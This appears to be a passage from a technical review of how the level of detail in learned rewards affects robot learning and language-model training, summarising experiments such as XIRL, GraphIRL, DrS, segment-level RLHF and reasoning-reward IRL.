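A language model wrote these milestones using only the instruction and no observations of people, and the simulator checked them exactly. The sweep therefore shows which level makes a usable reward for training a robot, but not which level inference would recover from behaviour. The best version divided storing leftovers into six milestones, but this is no evidence that the people who gave the demonstrations made six decisions.

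Demonstrations affected the rewards mainly through the expected time for each subtask. When the researchers replaced those times with an equal share of the time limit for each subtask, success fell from 49.2 to 43.1 per cent. Success was also lower when a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the lists of subtasks (45.7 per cent) than when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them (49.1 per cent).

The method may have worked partly because the simulator could check exactly whether a robot had reached each milestone. On ten tabletop tasks, Yin and colleagues compared their rewards with progress scores from Robometer, which had seen these tasks in training. Robots succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time with the exact milestones and 94.2 per cent with Robometer. With a different robot policy, the figures were 96.2 and 93.0 per cent. The researchers did not test physical robots. A physical kitchen has no simulator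 to check whether the chicken is in the bowl, so a robot would need a camera-based model to recognise the milestones, and that model would sometimes be wrong.

Practice hardly helped the robots with new combinations of steps. On 16 unfamiliar long tasks, they succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time, against 4.3 per cent for the best competing method and 3.5 per cent before practice. This tested the trained policy rather than the milestones, because the robots did not practise the new tasks with rewards for their subtasks. The results were better on 65 short tasks that the robots had seen in early training but not practised, where success rose from 17.0 to 20.5 per cent.

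### Loose and strict matching

"Coarse" and "fine" can also describe how closely a robot has to match a demonstration. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a loose match with a strict one. The method adapts a video generator to each task using three to five expert videos. At the start of every attempt, the generator produces a video of the task being done from the robot's starting position, and the robot earns rewards for following it.

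The coarse reward is the increase in similarity between the robot's view and a target frame in the film. Once the similarity passes a loose threshold, usually 0.85, the target moves forward by four frames. The loose threshold lets the robot stray somewhat from the filmed path, but a robot that leaves the path altogether stops advancing the target, even if it later succeeds at the task. The fine reward requires a similarity of about 0.98 to any frame later than the last one matched, and later frames earn more. A robot that reaches the handle by an unusual path can therefore still earn the fine reward.

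The researchers trained robots to open a drawer with the coarse reward alone, the fine reward alone, and both together. After 250,000 training steps, the robot with only the coarse reward had learned the overall motion of the arm but missed the handle. The robot with only the fine reward could grasp the handle but did not follow the motion needed to open the drawer. The robot with both rewards opened the drawer. Measurements on other tasks also showed that both rewards contributed.

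This suggests that a reward may need more than one level of detail, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of level, because the coarse reward follows the film in order, the fine one can skip ahead, and the two use different formulas. Both compare single frames, so neither treats a longer stretch of behaviour as one action.

The combined reward also avoided a mistake caused by a hand-written one. The standard reward for the drawer task rewards the gripper for moving closer to the handle, so a robot could earn it by pressing against the outside of the handle, where it couldn't pull. In the generated film, the arm rises, moves over the handle and comes down behind it. This may take the gripper further from the handle for part of the movement, but it ends up where it can open the drawer.

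## When the level decided whether a reward transferred

Most of those experiments used the same kind of robot to learn a reward and to practise with it. A learned reward is more useful if it transfers, meaning it works with a different body, in a different room or on different objects. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) points out that when a task moves to a new robot, the objective may stay the same while the shape, sensors and controls change. This suggests that a reward based on outcomes should still work after such a change, while one based on movements should not.

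Suppose a robot watches someone store leftovers and learns a reward for keeping its hand close to the path of the person's wrist. If the fridge then moves a metre to the right, the robot gets the most reward by letting go of the bowl where the shelf used to be. A robot with a shorter arm may not be able to follow the path at all. A reward for getting the food into the bowl and the bowl into the fridge avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on where the fridge is or how the arm moves.

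However, the outcome reward leaves out how the person did it. A robot could drip gravy across the floor, or push the eggs off the shelf to make room, and still earn the full reward. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) excluded single-door cabinets from its tests because a robot rewarded only for an open door easily learned to open them by kicking the side of the door.

A detailed reward doesn't have to be about the body, though. A reward for keeping the bowl level applies at every moment of the walk to the fridge, and it works for any hand that can carry a bowl. So when a reward fails to transfer, the cause may be what it measures rather than how finely it describes the behaviour.

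### A bishop that copies a queen

In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) studied the level of description in a simulation where the "bodies" were chess pieces. A queen moves across an empty board, and another piece tries to copy it. The copying piece can aim for only the queen's final square, each square where the queen stopped, or every square the queen passed over.

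If the queen moves three squares east and then three more, a bishop can reach the final square. It can't reach the square where the queen stopped halfway, because bishops stay on one colour. The bishop can therefore reach every target in the coarsest description, but not all of those in the finer ones.

Alissandrakis and colleagues also imagine a robot that learns to paint walls by watching a decorator. It could copy each brush stroke or throw a bucket of paint at the wall. They suggest judging the result by whether the paint covers the whole wall and leaves no stains on the windows or carpet. Checking extra outcomes like these can replace some of the information in the brush strokes, but only if somebody thinks to include them.

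### One path and twenty footsteps

*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, 2007) compared advice at two levels on LittleDog, a real robot with four legs and twelve motorised joints. The robot's controller plans a path for the body across rough ground, then footsteps along that path, then the joint movements. Even an expert would struggle to demonstrate the best foothold for every step of a crossing, so the researchers gave advice about paths and footsteps separately.

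Both kinds of advice shaped a single reward, w·φ(s). The features φ describe the position of the feet, including the slope and roughness of the ground around them and how stable a triangle the three stationary feet form. The learner has to find the weights w. For the path planner, the reward of a body position is an average over the footholds available from it. The advice then gives two kinds of constraint:

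w·μ(expert's path) ≥ w·μ(any other path) + 1

w·φ(expert's foothold) ≥ w·φ(any other foothold within reach) + 1

Here μ is the sum of the features along a path. The learner can violate a constraint for a penalty, since the advice may be imperfect. The two levels use the same features and weights but different choice sets, because a path is compared with other paths and a footstep with other footsteps.

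The researchers demonstrated one path across a fairly easy terrain and corrected 20 badly placed footsteps, which took about ten minutes. They then tested the robot on the same terrain and on a much harder one. These are the crossing times in seconds:

| Advice used | Training terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 | 45.7 |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
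| None | 40.3 | Fell |

The finer advice transferred better than the coarser advice. With footsteps only, the robot crossed the new terrain but took a roundabout route. With the path only, it fell even on the terrain used for the demonstration, which it had crossed without any learning. A path contains little information about where to put each foot, and on this ground a badly placed foot could make the robot fall.

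The robot, controller and features stayed the same, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the level. But the amount of advice also changed, from one path to 20 footsteps, and the best version had both. The table gives only one time for each condition, so it doesn't show how much the times vary.

In a simulated grid of 100 rooms, Kolter and colleagues compared their method, which used advice at two levels, with an ordinary one that learned from complete step-by-step demonstrations. They gave both the same number of demonstrated actions. On new grids, their method worked better when there were few demonstrations. The ordinary method did better when there were many, because it planned every step exactly instead of choosing rooms first. In this case the hierarchy mainly reduced the amount of data needed. In *The Stanford LittleDog*, Kolter and Ng (2010) later combined learning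 with rapid replanning so that the robot could recover from errors on terrain it had not encountered before the run.

### Learning from other bodies

Whether a subgoal can be reached can also depend on the body. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person can scoop up all five at once, but a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. A robot with that limitation that learned the subgoal "all five pens in the hand" could never reach it, although it could complete the task.

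XIRL avoids naming subgoals and learns a measure of progress from videos of several bodies. The program picks a frame from one video and finds the closest match in another, then looks for the closest match to that back in the first video. If the round trip starts at frame t and returns on average to frame μ, the loss is (μ − t)². Training an image network φ to reduce this loss brings together frames from the same stage of the task, even when one agent is much slower. The reward is then

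r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average of φ over the final frames of the demonstrations, and κ sets the scale. The reward rises towards zero as the scene comes to look more like a finished task.

In the main test, an agent in a flat simulated world had to sweep three objects into a target zone. Three of the four agents were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a gripper with two movable arms. The longest stick could sweep up all three objects at once. The gripper often moved one at a time, and the gripper's demonstrations lasted 2.3 times as long on average. Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of three agents and used it to train the fourth, leaving out each agent in turn. The left-out agent learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards.

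This shows that a reward can transfer to a new body when it contains no actions. It doesn't show that a reward about movements would have failed, because the competing rewards also came from video and none of them scored actions. The rewards differed in how they learned features from the images. The variety of bodies in the training videos may also have mattered, since a network that had seen only long sticks might not have learned to ignore their shape. All of the videos showed successes. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses this limitation by studying demonstrations that sometimes fail.

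### Positions instead of pixels

XIRL works less well when the colours and objects in the new scene look different from those in the videos. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) keeps XIRL's method of aligning videos and its distance-based reward, but replaces the images with a box around each object and the distances between the boxes. The method, GraphIRL, therefore discards colour and texture before learning begins.

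In one version of the sweeping task, both the agent's body and the appearance of the scene were new. The gripper succeeded 58 per cent of the time with GraphIRL and 35 per cent with XIRL. For the long stick, the figures were 99 and 56 per cent. The researchers also learned rewards from videos of people, used them to train policies for a robot arm in simulation, and ran these policies on a real arm. These are the success rates over 15 attempts:

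| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Push a cube to a target | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 53% | 60% |

The features made most of the difference here, because both methods scored progress on the whole task and the robot used the same controls and learning algorithm with each. The network also contributed. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the part that models how objects interact, success at pushing in simulation fell from 80 to 61 per cent, which was still well above the 19 per cent that XIRL reached even with longer training.

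The surgical robot's cutting reward transferred to curves for a similar reason, since it used the distance from the line as a feature.

### Leaving out the robot

GraphIRL still includes the robot among the objects it tracks. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) removes the robot, so the reward depends only on the other objects. It also gives more weight to objects that have moved, and it divides long tasks into subtasks. To do this, GORDON first learns a reward for the whole task. This reward tends to rise in steps, and GORDON cuts the demonstrations where the reward changes sharply. It then learns a new reward and a separate policy for each subtask.

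The researchers tested it on four long simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations of each. In one, the robot had to open a box and put two shoes inside. The first three columns show how often it completed everything up to that point, and the last gives the average success rate on all four tasks:

| Reward | Box open | First shoe in | Second shoe in | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
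| GraphIRL | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written, whole task | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written, one per subtask | 99% | 74% | 69% | 49% |
| GORDON, one per subtask | 96% | 89% | 82% | 74% |

Success on the four tasks rose from 0 to 49 per cent between the two hand-written rewards, which suggests that dividing the task mattered a great deal. But the divided version also used a separate policy for each subtask, and a motion planner moved the robot's arm into position before each one began. Protopapa and colleagues did not test a single policy with subtask rewards, so the benefit of the rewards alone is unclear.

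Another experiment kept the subtasks the same and changed only the form of the reward. GORDON gives a bonus when a classifier judges that a subtask is complete. Without this bonus, the policies for the first and second shoe succeeded 2.5 and 0 per cent of the time. With it, they succeeded 99 and 95 per cent of the time. The robot therefore needed a clear signal that it had finished a subtask, as well as a suitable level of description.

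To test the effect of removing the robot, the researchers compared the total rewards for successful and failed attempts at the shoe task. All the rewards are negative, so a good reward should give successes a total closer to zero. They divided the average total for successes by the average for failures, which means that lower ratios are better:

| | Robot included | Robot removed |
|---|---|---|
| GraphIRL | 0.794 | 0.877 |
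| GORDON | 0.760 | 0.629 |

Removing the robot helped GORDON but made GraphIRL worse. GraphIRL may have been using the arm's position to judge how far the task had advanced, while GORDON could judge this from its record of which objects had moved. With errors added to the object positions, GORDON's ratio was 0.583 without the robot and 0.985 with it. XIRL's ratio rose from 0.898 in the original scene to 1.759 when the colours changed, meaning it then rated failures above successes.

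All these tests used the same robot, and Protopapa and colleagues say they left the robot out of the reward to focus it on the task, not to transfer it to other robots. A reward that doesn't depend on the robot should be easier to move to a new one. But it can't penalise a robot for gripping a shoe too hard unless the shoe visibly moves or changes shape.

### Stages for unfamiliar objects

The clearest evidence that dividing a reward helps it transfer comes from DrS, the method that REDS outperformed on the table leg. It combines a stage number with a learned score:

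R(s) = k + ⅓·tanh(Dₖ(s))

The simulator supplies the current stage, k. The classifier Dₖ learns to tell attempts that got past stage k from those that did not. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so the reward in one stage is always lower than in the next.

Mu and colleagues learned the rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new policies on others. For picking up objects and moving them to a target, they used 74 objects for learning and about 1,600 for testing. They used 10 taps for learning and 50 new ones for testing, and 4 cabinet doors for learning and 6 new ones for testing. The robots learned better with these rewards than with the stage number alone. On the object-moving and tap tasks, they did about as well as with hand-written rewards.

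The researchers then varied the number of stages in the pick-and-place task, which originally had three: approaching the object, moving it to the target and holding still. With two stages, robots could still learn to handle new objects but needed more practice, and with one stage they failed to learn. On the original objects, however, the one-stage reward had worked about as well as the three-stage one.

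This experiment varied how finely the reward divided the task, but kept the robot, its motor commands and the learning algorithm the same. It also varied the amount of supervision, because the simulator still supplied correct stage numbers for the new objects. A robot whose reward had three stages therefore received a reliable signal that it had grasped an unfamiliar object, while a robot whose reward had one stage did not.

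The stage numbers don't explain the whole result, since robots had little success with those alone. Adding them to a reward from GAIL, an imitation method, didn't help. Like adversarial IRL, GAIL trains a discriminator to distinguish the robot's behavior from the expert's, which becomes impossible once the robot imitates the expert well. DrS compares successes with failures, which remain different however good the robot becomes.

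A one-stage reward was enough for some simpler changes. In a maze, the reward still worked after the researchers moved two gates. The learned reward favoured going through a gate whenever one appeared in the nine squares around the agent, whereas the option-based reward of Hwang and colleagues depended on where the doorways were. A one-stage reward also trained a simulated cheetah to run after the researchers made its front leg joints harder to move. Mu and colleagues suggest that a reward for approaching, grasping and moving an object could suit both two-fingered and three-fingered grippers, but they did not test this.

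### When the movement matters

More recent work on robot hands often uses both levels. Copying movements can work well when the human and robot bodies are similar. In *X-Sim* (2025), a method that translated human hand motion into robot commands did well on kitchen tasks, where the person and the robot moved in similar ways. It failed on tabletop tasks, where the robot could not make some of the person's movements.

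One compromise is to use the person's movements but not reward the robot for copying them. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) bases the reward on the path of the object and uses the person's hand only to choose a good starting position for the robot. The robot then has to find its own way to move the object. The reward is detailed because it covers the whole path, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the hand.

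One part of the reward in *InterMimic* (2025) encourages a simulated body to move roughly like the person it imitates, and another tracks the object and the points of contact. The first part allows for differences between bodies, whereas the second assumes that the physical interaction with the object should stay the same.

Hammering shows why it can help to reward the movement as well. In *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot rewarded only for bringing a hammer to a nail might pick the hammer up by the head, which would earn the reward but leave the robot unable to strike the nail. A robot that tracks a person's hand learns a proper grip, but it can't adapt if the nail is somewhere else.

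Their method trains a single policy on both problems at once. In a fraction p of the simulations, the robot earns rewards for closely following a few seconds of human motion, including the fingers and their contacts with the object. In the rest, it starts far from the person's path and has to bring the object to a randomly shifted target. There it earns a reward for reaching the target and some guidance for its wrist, but nothing for its fingers. The policy maximises

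p · (tracking reward) + (1 − p) · (target reward)

Because both kinds of simulation train the same policy, the robot can use the person's grip to reach targets that the person never demonstrated. Kuang and colleagues report that their method was better at adapting to new situations and producing usable grips than the methods they compared it with. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also argues for the finer level. Its method uses human hand motion to simplify reward design and steer the robot towards reliable ways of handling objects.

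In both methods, researchers decided which parts of the movement to reward. The hammer example therefore shows what a good reward may need to contain, but not that a learner could infer it from behaviour. A person's grip on a hammer is part of the task, while the height of their elbow probably isn't, and a learner may not be able to tell this from one recording.

Some robot policies can now adapt to a new body without training on a reward. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general policy that transferred directly between robots, including on a task that involved putting a shirt into a bag. The human operators had used one arm of the original robot to hold the bag open and the other to insert the shirt, but the policy found strategies that suited the new robot. It performed even better when it was given pictures of the next subgoal, generated by another model, that showed grasps and clothing arrangements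 the new robot could achieve.

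## Language models: tokens, steps and whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is often only part of a word. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives "Brit", "ce" and "cod" as examples from Llama 3.1. As with movement, a developer has to choose what counts as one action. It can be a single token, a phrase, a sentence, a step of reasoning, a turn in a conversation or the whole answer.

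An annotator who compares two chatbot answers makes one choice between two known alternatives, so the learner doesn't have to guess the choice set or the number of choices, as it does with a person's actions in a kitchen. It still has to work out which parts of an answer the annotator liked. With demonstrations, such as worked solutions to maths problems, the learner again has to guess the choices, because nobody knows where the writer's decisions began and ended.

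### One false sentence in three

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to store leftover rice. Answer A reads: "Cool the rice quickly. Put it in the fridge in a sealed container. It will keep for two weeks." The last sentence is false and could make somebody ill. Answer B contains only good advice, and 88 per cent of annotators prefer it. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, B's reward is 2 higher than A's.

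A whole-answer reward records only this total. In the simplest kind of training, every token in A gets the same penalty, so the model becomes less likely to write the false sentence but also less likely to write the two true ones.

A sentence-level reward has to divide the difference of 2 among the sentences. It could subtract two thirds of a point from each sentence or the full 2 points from the last one, and both fit the comparison equally well. The same problem arises when dividing a reward among the steps inside an option. Other comparisons can help narrow the choice. For example, if annotators split evenly between B and a version of A that says the rice keeps for a day, the false sentence must be worth 2 less than its correction.

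That inference assumes an answer's reward is the sum of its sentences' rewards. If the learner averages them instead, the false sentence has to score 6 less than its correction to lower a three-sentence answer's reward by 2. Adding three harmless sentences would then halve the penalty. The reward for a sentence also has to depend on what comes before it, since "It will keep for two weeks" would be true after "Freeze the rice".

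*Mask-DPO* (2025) uses labels to identify which sentences are at fault instead of inferring it. A separate model marks each sentence as true or false, and training uses only the true sentences of preferred answers and the false sentences of rejected ones. It would exclude A's first two sentences from training. But the labels cover only factual accuracy, so they can't show whether annotators also preferred B for being friendlier.

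### Rewards learned from preferences

*Mask-DPO* adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward for each answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β·ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is usually the model before training, and β sets the scale. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If training doubles a token's probability, that token's reward is β·ln 2.

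These token rewards are hard to interpret as preferences, partly because training constrains only their total. In the soft-value model of junctions, the logarithm of an action's probability is Q − V, which includes the value of what comes later. A token can therefore score well because it tends to lead to good text, and reading that score as a preference for the token itself is another way of mistaking means for ends.

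In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues compared this implied reward with an explicit one, which computes a score from the model's internal representation of the answer. They used the same data, loss and six starting models for both. The implied reward was worse at ranking answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues traced the weakness to the implied reward's reliance on particular tokens. Such a reward might penalise "two weeks" but not "a fortnight". But both rewards scored whole answers, so the experiment didn't vary the level at which people's preferences were explained.

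Yin and colleagues did vary it. Their method starts a new segment wherever a language model is unsure what the next token will be, on the assumption that words within a phrase are easier to predict. It then learns a reward for each segment from preferences between whole answers, by minimising the average of

−ln σ(e(preferred) − e(rejected)), with e(y) = (1/T)·Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

where T is the number of segments, aₜ is a segment and sₜ is the prompt and all the text before it. The researchers also learned rewards for tokens, sentences and whole answers, and used each reward to train the same small model, Phi3-mini. The two scores below are win rates against a reference model's answers, with another language model as judge:

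| What counts as one action | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

The segment-level reward also did best with two other models, although with those models the token-level reward beat the whole-answer reward on both tests. A setting that produced shorter segments led to a weaker model. The settings that worked well gave segments of roughly 10 to 22 tokens.

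Two hybrid tests show that the segment rewards helped by giving the model more detailed feedback during training. When the researchers learned rewards by segment but trained the model on a single score for each answer, it won 27.2 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval, almost exactly the whole-answer result. So the segment rewards don't seem to have captured people's preferences between answers any better. The opposite combination, a whole-answer reward applied to segments, reduced the win rate to 14.4 per cent, below the model's starting rate.

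How Yin and colleagues adjusted the rewards mattered even more than the level. They adjusted each reward for its position in the answer, and with simpler adjustments or none, the segment method scored only 17 to 20 per cent on AlpacaEval.

In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) changed only the training. They learned an ordinary reward for whole answers from human preferences, then grouped the model's tokens into "macro actions", which are options in Sutton and colleagues' sense. During training, they estimated the value of each macro action and adjusted its probability as a whole. With five tokens per macro action, a 100-token answer contains 20 actions, which makes it easier to connect an early choice with a reward at the end.

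Treating 3, 5 or 10 tokens or the whole answer as one action earned higher rewards than treating each token as an action, and training reached the same reward 1.7 to 2 times as fast. The best length depended on the task and the measure. For summaries, treating the whole answer as one action earned the most reward, but GPT-4 rated the summaries from chunks of five highest. For dialogue, chunks of ten earned the most reward. Human judges preferred the new method's summaries to those from token-level training in 74 per cent of comparisons for a small model and 69 per cent for a larger one. For dialogue the figures were 52 and 56 per cent, but each came from only 50 comparisons, too few to distinguish them from an even split. Because the reward model was the same throughout, these results show how best to use a reward but not what to infer from people's choices.

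### Rewards learned from worked solutions

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing the level of inference itself. They learn a reward from experts' written reasoning and use it to train a language model. The reward for a solution y with T tokens is

R(y) = (1/T)·Σ mₜ·r(yₜ)

where r depends on the token and everything before it, and mₜ is 1 for the tokens that count and 0 for the rest. As in other adversarial IRL, updates to r widen the following gap and updates to the language model close it:

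average R for expert solutions − average R for the model's solutions

The researchers scored either the last token only, every fifteenth token, or every token. A reward given at the last token can be based on the whole solution.

In practice, a classifier learns to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good ones include the experts' solutions and any of the model's own that reach the same answer. The bad ones are the model's other attempts and expert solutions with errors added. Because both groups contain expert and model solutions, the classifier can't separate them just by recognising the experts' style.

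In every version, the program averages a solution's rewards into one number before updating the language model. The comparison therefore varies how finely the reward is learned while the feedback stays at the level of the whole solution. These are the percentages of school maths problems from GSM8K that each model solved at the first attempt:

| Model | Imitating the solutions | Reward at the last token | At every 15th token | At every token |
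|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

The last-token reward was the best of the three in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, though on medical questions the versions were never more than 2.5 points apart. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of finer rewards to the classifier's mistakes, which have more effect when every token counts. The labels probably contribute too, because they apply to whole solutions. As in the rice example, a classifier that scores every token has to mark the correct opening steps of a failed solution as bad.

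Finer rewards were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution and guessed that the error was where the reward fell most sharply. With a reward at every token, the guess was within one token of the error 48 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. With a reward every fifteenth token, the guess was the right stretch up to 86 per cent of the time, but chance would have given 56 per cent. The classifier was trained on expert solutions with added errors, so natural mistakes might be harder to find.

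People wrote the GSM8K solutions, while language models wrote the demonstrations for the other two subjects. Even on GSM8K, the experiment tested whether the reward helped a model reach correct answers, not whether it matched what the writers cared about. A writer may include a step because the solution needs it, or because it makes the solution easier for a pupil to follow.

The available expert data sometimes limits the choice of level. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) learns from questions paired with expert answers, without the reasoning in between. Many lines of reasoning could lead to the same answer, so its reward depends only on the question and the answer. *rePIRL* (2026) has full expert solutions and learns a reward for each token without token labels. It gives a practical reason for recovering a reward instead of copying the expert, which is that a developer can add a penalty for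 length if the expert's reasoning is repetitive. As with the penalty for hot surfaces, the effect would depend on getting the scale of the learned reward right.

In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat each token of computer code as a basic action and infer the intention behind each stretch of code, which acts as a hidden option. Under their prior, an intention carries over from one token to the next with a probability of about α, so it lasts about 20 tokens on average if α is 0.95. Models trained this way on a billion tokens of code scored about 4 points higher on programming tests than models given ordinary next-token training. Like Cundy and Filan's Wikipedia experiment, this suggests that hidden options help to predict human behaviour. But the method learns the intentions and a way of acting on them, not a reward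 that explains why the programmer had them.

### Rewards that researchers designed

Other studies vary the level of a reward that researchers wrote themselves. Their results, like those on robot milestones, concern training rather than inferring rewards from people.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Milestones over Outcome*, built geometry problems from computer-checked proofs and turned each proof step into a subgoal, a number that the model had to find, such as the ratio of two lengths. The reward is the share of subgoals the model gets right. They then left some subgoals out of the reward at random. Average accuracy on five tests fell steadily as more were left out, from 37.0 per cent with all subgoals rewarded to 33.5 per cent when only the final answer counted. But on LiveBench-Reasoning, a test of general reasoning outside geometry, the model did best with 30 per cent of the subgoals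 left out.

Chen and colleagues suggest, on weak evidence, that training on fewer subgoals can transfer better to other subjects. A stricter reward, which gave credit only if every subgoal was right, raised the larger model's LiveBench score from 20.0 to 25.0 per cent but lowered the smaller model's from 19.5 to 13.5. Hiding subgoals at random also isn't the same as describing a proof more coarsely, because it can remove an important step and keep a trivial one. The reward can't exceed 1 however many subgoals there are, which may be why adding subgoals did less harm here than adding milestones did in the robot tasks in *StructRL*.

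A designer can also score one action in more detail without dividing it. When a language model calls a tool such as a search engine, *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) separately scores the tool's name, the names of its settings and their values. A call with one setting earns 1 on a scale from −3 to 3 if only the value is wrong. An all-or-nothing rule would treat the same call as a complete failure. Qian and colleagues report that this finer scoring made training more stable and effective.

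*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward for tasks that take many turns. Suppose two attempts at a science experiment both score 0.4. In one, the model collects the right objects but misreads the result, and in the other it reasons well but misses an object. Ordinary training compares each attempt's total score with the group average. If these are the only two attempts, both scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them.

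In the new method, the researchers list the subtasks beforehand, and the model grades its own attempt at each one from 1 to 5. The share of the total reward R that goes to subtask k is

R·(gₖ − 1) / Σ(gⱼ − 1)

where gₖ is its grade and the sum runs over all the subtasks. With grades of 5 for collecting and 1 for reasoning, all 0.4 goes to collecting. The other attempt has the opposite grades, so the average share for each subtask is 0.2. The method therefore gives the first attempt +0.2 for collecting and −0.2 for reasoning, before weighting the subtasks by importance. It applies each adjustment mainly around the turn that the model named as decisive. The model can't inflate its score by grading itself generously, because the grades only divide a total that the environment has set.

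The gain was largest on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments that allows 30 turns, where the score rose by 11.5 points. The score rose by 9.8 points on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. On a question-answering task and a research-writing task, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The number of turns allowed doesn't explain this pattern alone, since FrozenLake and the research-writing task both allow ten. Terzolo and colleagues found that the method helped most when attempts often did well on one subtask and badly on another.

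These figures compare ordinary training with the full method, which also lets the model reflect on failed attempts and retry them, so dividing the reward may account for only part of the gain. The experiment didn't compare longer and shorter lists of subtasks, though the researchers needed several tries to find a good list for each task. They recommend stages that follow one another, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the list contained general skills instead, such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to choose the same turn as decisive for all of them, and the method again treated the attempt almost as a single action.
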